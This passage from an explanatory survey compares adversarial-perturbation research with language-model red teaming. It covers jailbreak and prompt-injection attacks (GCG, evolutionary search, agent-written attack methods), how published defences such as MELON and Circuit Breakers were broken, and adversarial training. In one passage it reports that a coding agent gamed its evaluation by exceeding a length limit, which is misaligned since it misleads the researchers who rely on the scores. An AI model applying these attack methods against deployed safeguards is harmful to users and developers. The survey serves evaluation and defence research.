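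The choice of description affects the results. A perturbation attack succeeds only if the model handled the input correctly before the change, whereas HarmBench counts every harmful reply as a success. As a baseline, Mazeika and colleagues sent their 200 requests to each model unchanged. The table shows the share of test cases that succeeded with and without a GCG suffix.

| Model | Request unchanged | Request with GCG suffix |
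|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83% | 90.5% |

GCG has similar success rates against Vicuna and Zephyr, but Zephyr carried out 166 of the 200 requests with no attack. Its developers had trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful outputs. Under the perturbation rule, researchers would exclude those 166 requests and report how many of the other 34 Zephyr carried out with the suffix. The published percentages imply at least 15. The two rules give the same result for Llama 2, which carried out none of the unchanged requests.

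GCG is therefore a perturbation method that researchers apply to a red-teaming problem. This weakens HarmBench's first contrast, which concerns how attackers build their inputs. It doesn't affect the claim that red teaming allows any input, because a prompt completely unlike the original request would count too.

### When the output alone doesn't settle the matter

The case for unlimited attacks assumes that testers can recognise a failure from the reply. HarmBench's judge does this for plain requests, using the target behaviour and the model's reply but not the prompt that produced the reply. For behaviours that come with a passage of background, Mazeika and colleagues also give the judge that passage, since a reply that refers to it may make little sense without it. Part of the input therefore affects the verdict even in a benchmark that allows any prompt.

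Dual-use requests cause a more serious difficulty. A programmer may want file-encryption code to protect customers' data, while a criminal may want the same code to hold a victim's files for ransom. The reply is identical, so no judge can tell from the reply alone whether the model has failed. Mazeika and colleagues found such requests throughout earlier red-teaming tests. One example involves a genetic technique that an attacker might misuse but that many students and researchers could want to learn about. They think legitimate users plausibly far outnumber attackers.

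In HarmBench, harm depends only on the output partly because the researchers went through their list several times and removed or rewrote many requests where it didn't. That makes the benchmark's results easier to interpret.

Copyright cases raised a similar problem. A story inspired by a novel can be hard to distinguish from a failed attempt to reproduce the novel, and only the failed attempt is a violation. HarmBench's judge therefore checks for the protected text itself.

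Outside a filtered benchmark, a model has to rely on what users say about themselves, and an attacker can lie. If a developer forbids dual-use replies to everyone, the model will refuse many legitimate users, which researchers call over-refusal, but permitting those replies will help some attackers. When a red-teaming method obtains a dual-use reply, the result may reflect a disagreement about the developer's policy instead of a weakness in the model.

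Repetition raises the opposite problem, because the output is clearly harmful but gives the user nothing new. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in harmful text, which the model then repeats. Mazeika and colleagues' rules for judging replies exclude answers that are vague, very short or harmless, and those that discuss the behaviour without carrying it out. These rules apply only to the reply, so a full copy of a harmful passage could satisfy them.

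To exclude text that the model merely copied from the prompt, testers have to compare the reply with the prompt and identify what the model added. Red teaming can do without a limit on changes, but it still needs rules about which inputs make a fair test. OpenAI, for example, applied validity filters to GPT-Red's attacks. The right rule also depends on how people will use the model. Repeating an insult to the person who typed it does little harm, but a bot that posts the same insult in public may do a lot.

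### Altered images and chat models

Many chat models can read pictures as well as text, so an attacker can change a reply of any length by slightly altering an image's pixels. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* gave an early example in 2023, and *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* reported a similar result the same year.

HarmBench includes 110 behaviours that combine a picture with a request about it. In one, the picture shows a lock and the user asks how to open it without a key. Mazeika and colleagues attacked the pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), changing the whole picture in one attack and only a patch of it in another. They also wrote the request into the picture as ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of test cases that succeeded.

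| Model | No attack | PGD, whole picture | PGD, patch | Request written in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 23 | 65 | 36 | 2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 69 | 75 | 73 | 15 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 46 | 83 | 82 | 9 |
| GPT-4V | 16 | – | – | 20 |

The altered pictures made a large difference to InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat. LLaVA already carried out most of the requests, so its 75% mainly reflects weak safety training. PGD needs the model's weights, which Mazeika and colleagues did not have for GPT-4V.

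In these tests, the attacker needs to preserve the picture's content because a model that no longer recognises the lock can't give useful advice about opening it. The attack matches adversarial perturbations on HarmBench's first three contrasts, since it makes a limited change to a given picture and keeps the meaning. It matches red teaming on the last two, because the target is a generative model and a developer could respond by restricting harmful outputs.

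That reason doesn't apply when the request doesn't refer to a picture. Mazeika and colleagues also took text-only requests, attached an image of random values to each, and optimised the image with PGD. The image had no original meaning to preserve, so the attacker could make it look like anything. The three open models carried out between 49% and 66% of the requests. PGD can therefore run with or without a meaningful starting input.

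Other attacks on the same kind of model don't seek harmful text at all. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, a paper on defending these models, show one given a photograph of a tray with a sandwich and chips. After small changes to the pixels, the model described a man riding a skateboard down a ramp. To find such changes, the attacker solves

maximise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

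where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and φ is the encoder that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The attack moves those numbers as far as it can from their original values, and the description goes wrong as a result.

A sentence about skateboarding is harmless and would be correct for another photograph, so a developer can't fix the problem by forbidding it. Liu and colleagues instead train the encoder so that the model describes the altered picture as it described the original, which is a form of smoothness. This attack would count as red teaming under only the last of HarmBench's contrasts, and that contrast describes just a tendency.

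Some researchers now also use the term "red teaming" for testing for this kind of error. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested 13 models that answer questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next or whether a robot has completed its task. They built 832 test cases, each with a picture, a question and a known correct answer. They argue that harm and refusal are the wrong things to measure for such models, because a mistaken judgement about traffic can be dangerous without breaking any content policy.

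The attackers couldn't see the weights of the models under attack, so they prepared the pictures on other models. Most of the gradient-based attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The best attack with a limit on change produced wrong answers in 54.6% of test cases, averaged over the 13 models. But the models answered 32.9% of the questions incorrectly with no attack, and these errors count as successes in the attack figures, so the attack raised the error rate by about 22 percentage points. Blending the original with a picture of a different outcome, which needs no optimisation and is easy to see, raised it by about 12 points.

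An attack that altered only selected regions of the picture scored 33.0%, almost exactly the error rate without an attack. A reader who saw only the 33.0% could conclude that the method works a third of the time. The perturbation condition prevents this mistake by requiring the model to answer correctly before the attack. A test described as red teaming needs the same requirement if it measures wrong answers instead of harmful ones.

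### Prompt injection limits where the attacker writes

The author of a malicious web page can't change what a user asks an AI agent to do, but can usually write anything on the page. The attacker faces a limit on place instead of a limit on how much the meaning changes. If u stands for the user's and developer's instructions and s for the outside material, the attack succeeds if the attacker can write some s such that

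J(f(u, s), u) = 1.

The judge needs to see u as well as the model's action, because the same action can be right for one user and a breach for another. As with an image classifier, failure depends on the input, but here it depends on a part that the attacker can't change. Testers can therefore know the right behaviour in advance without limiting the wording of s, as can researchers who test the stolen phone.

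The closest equivalent to prompt injection in image research is a patch attack, in which the attacker changes only one region of the picture. In both cases the attacker controls a small part of the input. A patch can change some pixels completely, so a limit on the size of each change would not describe it well. Counting the altered words on a web page would also be a poor way to describe a prompt injection, since one new sentence may be enough for the attack to work.

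Lou and colleagues' results suggest that the channel an attack uses matters a great deal. Their most successful attack left the picture unchanged and added misleading instructions to the text prompt. It led to wrong answers in 64.8% of test cases, more than any of the image attacks. That attacker could write directly in the prompt, which is a stronger position than writing on a web page the model might read. They tested defences on nine models. Two defences that clean up the picture left the attack's success rate at about 65%. A third, which also rewrites the text and adds a protective suffix, reduced it to 43.9%.

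Gilmer and colleagues' question about who is watching also applies here. If a person reads the page before the agent does, the attacker must make the instructions look innocent or hide them, which puts the attack on the third level. If the agent browses alone, the attack is closer to the fifth.

Three of HarmBench's contrasts still describe prompt injection fairly well. The attacker composes new text, the text can have any meaning, and the target is a generative model. The attack is "unbounded" only within the space the attacker controls. The contrast about training doesn't fit, because developers can't forbid actions that are part of the agent's job. The agent has to behave as though the attacker's instructions were absent while still using the facts on the page. This resembles the smoothness researchers want from a classifier, except that the agent must ignore changes of almost any size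 if they are instructions and respond to small ones if they are relevant information.

### Harmful replies to prompts close to a given one

Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, deliberately combined the two problems. Their method, DART, starts from a set of reference prompts and looks for a version of each that makes the model's reply as harmful as possible without moving too far from the original. In symbols, it tries to

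maximise the average of R(P, M(T(P))) over all reference prompts P, subject to dist(P, T(P)) ≤ ε for each one.

M is the model under attack, T is the attacker's rewriting of the prompt, and R measures how harmful the reply is. The formulation combines a limit on change from perturbation research with an objective from red teaming, and it doesn't use a correct label.

The limit exists to help the tester, a reason that Gilmer and colleagues' levels don't cover. A developer may want to know which topics a model handles badly, but an unrestricted attacker tends to drift toward whatever inputs work. Failures on prompts close to ordinary ones are also more likely to affect ordinary users, who might make a similar typo or choose similar words but would never type a GCG suffix.

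DART works in four steps:

1. It converts the reference prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence.
2. A trained model adds a change to those numbers, with a penalty during training if the change is larger than ε.
3. Another program turns the altered numbers back into text.
4. The target model replies, and a classifier's toxicity score for the reply becomes the attacker's reward.

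This limit is less strict than a fixed cap on pixel changes, because the penalty discourages large changes but does not prevent them, and the conversion back into text is only approximate. Nöther and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the finished prompts were to the originals. For up to 100 toxic replies per setting, they checked by hand whether the reply was still related to the original prompt.

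The table gives their results for Vicuna. The success rates are the share of altered prompts whose replies the classifier labeled toxic. One set of reference prompts came from Ganguli and colleagues' human red-teamers, and the other consisted of everyday instructions. The similarity and relevance figures are for the red-teamers' prompts. A similarity of 1 means no change.

| Budget ε | Success, red-teamers' prompts | Success, everyday instructions | Similarity to original | Toxic replies still relevant |
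|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.86 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0.74 | 82% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 45.1% | 0.48 | 53% |

The attack rarely worked with the two smaller budgets. Most of its successes came with the largest budget, where nearly half of the toxic replies were unrelated to the original prompt. Llama 2 was much harder to attack, and even with the largest budget, the attack produced toxic replies to only 3.4% of the red-teamers' prompts.

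The results for everyday instructions need more caution. At a budget of 0.5, only 28% of Vicuna's toxic replies were relevant to the original instruction. The paper lists identical relevance figures for budgets of 0.5 and 2 on all three models it tested, which may be a copying error. In one example, the original prompt asks for a café slogan. The altered prompt adds a mention of blood, and Vicuna's slogan mentions it too. The user didn't want such a slogan, but it isn't much of a safety failure. Limiting the distance between embeddings doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, which was also a problem for attacks on text classifiers.

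Nöther and colleagues compared DART with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, much like Perez and colleagues' attacker but with a heavy penalty for straying from the reference prompt. Against a small model based on GPT-2, the strictest version succeeded on 1.9% of the red-teamers' prompts, fewer than the 2.3% that drew toxic replies without any changes. They attribute this to such an attacker having to rewrite the whole prompt one token at a time, even when only a word or two should change. Mazeika and colleagues' distinction between altering an input and composing one therefore matters in practice, because a method built to compose prompts can be poor at making small changes to them.

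DART falls on the perturbation side of that distinction, and it also limits how much the input can change. It aims to keep the input's meaning but often fails when larger changes are allowed. It still resembles red teaming in that it targets a generative model and testers judge failure from the model's reply. A developer could therefore respond by restricting toxic outputs instead of making the model's replies less sensitive to small changes in the input.

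## Whether automated search can find a model's worst failures

When an attack fails, either the model resists every input the rules allow or the search has missed one that works. If an attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 60%, but a better attack might bring it lower. The value of a robustness test therefore depends on how strong the search is, and researchers can check this much more easily for image classifiers than for language models.

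### Why gradient search works on image classifiers

Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does. The loss also matches the attacker's goal. A classifier with ten labels can't choose the correct one if it gives that label a probability below 10%, so any change that raises the loss above about 2.3 always causes an error.

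Researchers can also test the search itself, because an attacker who can change a picture without limit can always succeed by replacing it with a different one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a precise version of this test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.5, every value can reach 0.5, so the attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey. A classifier that always sees the same grey picture can do no better than guess. If it appears to do better under attack, the attack is faulty because it has missed a change that exists.

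*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists other checks, which compare attacks with each other. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Trying 100,000 random changes shouldn't reveal errors that gradient search missed. If a defence fails these checks, it may have left the errors in place and only made the gradient useless for finding them.

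### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had argued, but not proved, that their defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on useless gradients, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

Many such defences put a cleaning program g in front of the classifier f to remove any perturbation, so the combined model is f(g(x)). If g includes a step such as rounding, a tiny change in x usually has no effect on its output. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. But the cleaned picture should look almost the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x and the slope of g should be about 1. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real cleaning program to get the picture that the classifier would see, then computed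 the gradient as if the program had done nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the cleaned picture g(x).

This approximation was good enough to find errors over many steps. Some other defences altered each picture at random, and for those the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

The new attacks completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other, while staying within the perturbation limits in the original papers. Accuracy with the six fell to between 0% and 9%, though some of them were tested without the adversarial training their designers had added. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscated gradients.

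A computer ran each search, but people had to work out why a defence blocked the usual attack and then write a new attack. They also had to rebuild the defences, which took five times as long as testing them, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that nobody would need to tune for each defence. They identified two reasons why ordinary PGD can fail: its fixed step size may suit one model and not another, and the usual loss flattens out when a classifier is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 1, which converts to a 73% probability of "cat". Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every label the same but pushes the probability so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to 100%. The gradient almost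 vanishes and PGD fails, although the classifier is no more robust.

Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress slows, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10% for 13 classifiers.

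AutoAttack soon became a standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that uses it to assess more than 120 defended models. But a stronger attack may still break a model that survives AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed only as the minimum test for a new defence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the checks for obfuscated gradients don't catch every case either, so passing them doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

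### Why search is weaker on language models

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and an attacker can't move smoothly from one to another. Zou and colleagues compared GCG, which tests whole-token replacements, with two earlier methods that treated the choice of tokens as continuous during the search. GCG made Llama-2 produce a specified harmful text 57% of the time, while the earlier methods never succeeded on Llama-2 or Vicuna.

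GCG probably missed many attacks as well. When it searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 56% of them against Llama-2. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new requests. The two sets of requests were different, but a search tailored to one request should do at least as well as a general one, because the general suffix is among those it could find. The lower figure suggests that the tailored searches often failed to find suffixes that would have worked.

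The search is also expensive. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and tested 512 candidate suffixes at each step, so a single run needs

500 × 512 = 256,000

queries to choose about 20 tokens. On image classifiers, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reported in HarmBench that GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one test case. At that rate, producing one for each of the benchmark's 400 text behaviours in turn would take more than five days. This cost encourages researchers to run weaker searches, which make models look safer than they are.

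Longer runs don't always help either, because GCG's loss measures only how likely the model is to begin by agreeing to the request. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on four open models, it became more effective against other models during the first half of the run and less effective after that, even though the loss didn't go back up. GCG also failed on some requests against GPT-3.5, but nearly all of them worked after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each by hand. Rando and colleagues note that many successful attacks use role-play, persuasion or a series of messages, which are hard to optimise automatically.

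Language models also lack an equivalent of the grey-picture check. Nobody knows in advance whether any prompt will make a particular chatbot produce a particular harmful reply, so a failed search might mean that no such prompt exists. Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2025 that even attacks with no limits on the input needed considerable manual effort to break language models.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* proposes a test as a partial substitute. Brute force first finds a prompt that makes a model produce some rare piece of text. An attack then searches the same set of prompts for one that produces the same text. At least one such prompt exists, so if the attack finds none, the attack is at fault. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because brute force can only find prompts that aren't too rare.

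### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues carried out the broadest test of adaptive attacks on language models, targeting 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of these defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate classifier to filter inputs or outputs, and the rest rely on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

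The researchers used four kinds of attack:

1. Gradient search, using GCG.
2. Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model received a description of the defence and learned from 32 sessions of five attempts each.
3. Evolutionary search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
4. A public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

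The researchers tested each defence only against the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used evolutionary search and human attackers against the eight defences tested on AI agents, and reinforcement learning against the other four. They used gradient search against only one defence and describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable, a sharp change from image research.

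Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. These rates are generally the share of harmful requests or scenarios on which the attack succeeded at least once. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request it tried against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

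Knowing how a defence works could make an attack much stronger. A defence called MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material the agent read as containing an injection. Evolutionary search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios on one model without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design.

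The next table shows why fixed tests can mislead. It gives the percentage of prompt-injection scenarios in which a standard fixed attack and evolutionary search each succeeded against two models. Spotlighting marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and PIGuard is a filter.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
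|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, even without a defence, but evolutionary search broke it in three-quarters of the scenarios. A developer who had run only the fixed attack would have seen no problem. The search's success rates against GPT-5 Mini are well below the headline figure of 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe that running the search several times would raise them, but they didn't test this. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard resisted the search better than any other defence, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74% to 39%.

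These results are evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' view that an existing set of attacks can give a good indication of a model's robustness. They are stronger evidence against fixed prompts than against HarmBench, which includes methods that optimise new test cases for each model. Still, Nasr and colleagues found that general-purpose methods worked best when given feedback from the defence being attacked.

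### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared evolutionary search with the people in the competition on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries. The people collectively broke all 29 and needed fewer queries overall.

This doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than a program. Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, while the search had a single run, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The comparison covers only prompt injections and one of the three automated methods.

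The results do show that the search missed attacks that existed. People broke the roughly nine scenarios in which it found nothing, so its failures there weren't evidence that the systems were safe. The competition served much the same purpose as the grey-picture check does for image classifiers, but it was far more expensive and worked only for scenarios that somebody managed to break.

The experiments don't provide a ranking of the 12 defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. The experiments also don't show how much more successful a still stronger attacker could be.

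Automated attackers can also raise their score without achieving the real goal. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model more likely to echo it but revealed little about the model's robustness. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this. People may soon lose their advantage, since OpenAI's GPT-Red has already outperformed human red-teamers on one prompt-injection benchmark.

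### AI agents that write the attack algorithms

Even with automated search, people have done most of the work of adapting attacks to defences. *Claudini* (2026) gave this work to coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents received the code and results of more than 30 earlier attack methods. They then wrote a new attack method, rather than the jailbreaks themselves, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power and used the results to write the next one. Like GCG, these methods need the target model's weights.

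One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages safe or unsafe. The attacker tried to get it to label harmful requests safe, which is closer to fooling a classifier than to an ordinary jailbreak. Claude developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers then ran them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of the 40, while Claude's best methods from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

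In a second experiment, the agents wrote methods to find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A solution is known to exist, because an input of that length can include the ten tokens and an instruction to repeat them. As with the grey picture, any failure is therefore due to the search.

The researchers then tried the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections. The agents had not used this model or practised on prompt injections. The agents' best methods made the model print a word chosen by the attacker in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even with automatically tuned settings. Previous tests with standard methods had evidently understated how vulnerable such models were.

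The agents mostly combined and tuned ideas that people had already published. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 0.12 when it started with the full collection and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. Once it ran out of real improvements, Claude also began to game the evaluation by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random starting points. This lowered the loss on the practice request but didn't help on new ones. The researchers still recommend attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence.

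Agents can also improve attacks without access to a model's weights. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 edited a program that generates jailbreaks. After each edit, the program attacked several models, and a panel of three models judged the replies by majority vote. The agent kept edits that raised a score based mainly on the success rate, with smaller rewards for variety and coverage.

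To measure the value of rewriting the program, the researchers restricted what the agent could change in some runs against GPT-4.1. When it could adjust only numerical settings, an average of 46% of test cases succeeded late in the run. This rose to 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and to 79% when it could change anything in the program. Only one target model was tested this way, but the result suggests that methods with a fixed strategy, such as PAIR and TAP, miss some weaknesses.

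Gautam and colleagues then collected 200 successful prompts from a run against four moderately resistant models and tried them on five models that the agent hadn't attacked. On average, 40% of the prompts worked, 17 percentage points more than for the best of eight earlier collections. The researchers didn't optimise the prompts in any collection for the new models, so the result doesn't show how the agent would compare with an older method that could adapt to each target.

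A separate run against two more resistant models produced another 200 prompts, of which 12.2% worked on GPT-5.4, one of the two targets, and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which was not a target. The two runs together cost $116. These percentages measure how often a fixed set of prompts works, so they don't show that the models resist most attackers. An attacker who can keep searching needs only one success, and the agent had already found prompts that worked on GPT-5.4.

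## What training against attacks changes: smoother predictions or fewer permitted outputs

Developers can train a model on attacks that have worked against it, which is called adversarial training. In an image classifier, a known mathematical effect of this training is that the output changes less when the input changes slightly. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it affects a generative model differently, by restricting what the model can produce. The evidence supports this only in part. Whether a chatbot refuses still depends on the prompt, and OpenAI's largest red-teaming effort mostly trains models to continue their task as if the attacker's text were absent.

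### How adversarial training flattens a classifier

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Mądry and colleagues alternated between attacking the model and training it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a damaging change to each image in a batch, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

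The connection to smoothness comes from the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in which the most damaging change moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th value, that value adds ε|gᵢ|, so

max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε · Σ |gᵢ|.

To a first approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss. Training to reduce this penalty flattens the loss around each training image.

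A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, its loss is about 0.1. With a budget of 8/255 and slopes that average 0.01 in size, the penalty is about 0.96, so the worst loss is about 1.06 and the correct label's probability falls to 35%. If training cuts the slopes' average size to 0.001, the penalty is about 0.1 and the probability stays at about 82%.

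For a linear classifier with two labels, the attack lowers the correct label's score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that training against the attack differs from penalising large weights, because the attack's effect on the loss fades once the classifier is confident enough to absorb the shift.

For a neural network, the approximation can be wrong, because the loss may be flat at the original picture and still rise steeply a short distance away. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of pictures each version labelled correctly.

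| Training images | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack (FGSM) | Many-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step attacks resisted them almost perfectly but failed on every picture altered by PGD. It did better on pictures altered by FGSM than on unaltered ones, which suggests it had learned to recognise the alteration. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce excellent scores against that attack without making the network more robust in general.

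Training on PGD worked, but it cost about eight percentage points of ordinary accuracy. One explanation is that a flatter classifier has to give up features that do predict the label but that small changes can disrupt. Goodfellow's rule for when a defence reduces the total number of errors gives a sense of the price. The loss of 7.9 points on ordinary pictures pays off only if attackers supply at least

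7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3) ≈ 16%

of all inputs, since the gain under attack was 42.3 points.

Later classifiers improved on both figures. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and about 74% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. They used far more computing power than Mądry and colleagues had, and added large numbers of computer-generated training images. An attacker limited to invisible or barely visible changes could still defeat the classifier on about a quarter of these tiny pictures.

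### Smoothness training for language models

Because a word can't be changed by a small amount, FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. It uses several gradient steps to find a change to the embeddings, within a size limit, that raises the loss on the correct label. It then trains the model on the gradients collected at every step, which gets more use out of each attack.

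The objective has the same form as the one for images and also flattens the loss around each example. But most of the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text that a user could type. FreeLB also had a different purpose, which was mainly to improve performance on ordinary text. It slightly raised the average score of BERT's smaller version on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas smoothness had lowered accuracy on images.

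Mazeika and colleagues count FreeLB among several earlier projects that trained language models for smoothness. Each example had a correct label, and the training made the model more likely to keep predicting that label. None of these projects dealt with harmful replies.

### R2D2: training a chatbot on fresh attacks

Early attempts to train chatbots on automated jailbreaks were limited by the time needed to find attacks, since Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) takes about 20 minutes per test case. One team therefore trained on a fixed collection of harmful prompts and reported poor results. Another generated new attacks four times during training.

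For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues designed a method that updates the attacks continually, called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It keeps a pool of 180 test cases throughout training. Each test case xᵢ comes with a target tᵢ, the opening that the attacker wants the reply to have. R2D2 repeats the following steps 500 times:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
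3. Adjust the model's weights to lower the sum of three losses.
4. After every 50 repetitions, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks don't all become alike.

The first loss, the "away" loss, directly opposes the attack:

L_away = −log(1 − p(tᵢ | xᵢ)).

If the model gives the target opening a probability of 0.5, this loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is only about 0.01, so the loss has little further effect once the opening has become unlikely. The second, the "toward" loss, trains the model to give a fixed refusal instead:

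L_toward = −log p(refusal | xᵢ).

The third is the usual training loss on a collection of ordinary conversations, and it helps to keep the model useful.

The permanent pool of test cases saves most of the computation. The 500 repetitions involve 4,000 updates to test cases. Running GCG from scratch for each update, at 20 minutes a run, would take about 1,300 hours on one graphics processor. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight of them, or 128 processor-hours.

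The researchers applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, a small open model that had not yet been trained for chat. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously the most resistant models. Every other attack in the benchmark also succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same starting point with similar code.

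The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, which rewrite whole prompts, and the few-shot method from Perez and colleagues. On average across all the attacks, both Llama 2 models remained harder to break than the R2D2 model. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack at once.

Even the GCG result needs some caution. GCG searches for a prompt that makes a particular opening likely, and the away loss makes those openings unlikely. When the researchers ran GCG against the finished model, GCG's loss stayed high, so the attack was failing at its own objective. That could mean that no prompt within reach produces the harmful content, or only that this objective no longer leads to the prompts that do. The network trained on FGSM shows that a model can resist the attack it trained on and still be highly vulnerable to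 others, although R2D2 did much better than that network on attacks it had not trained on.

It is hard to tell from the published figures how much training against attacks reduces a model's usefulness. The R2D2 model, which was trained this way, scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5. But the two models also differed in the rest of their training, so the half-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks.

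### Refusing is still a decision about the input

R2D2's objective looks like the one for image classifiers with the budget removed. In idealised form, it is to

minimise over θ the average over behaviours b of [ max p(b | x) over all prompts x ],

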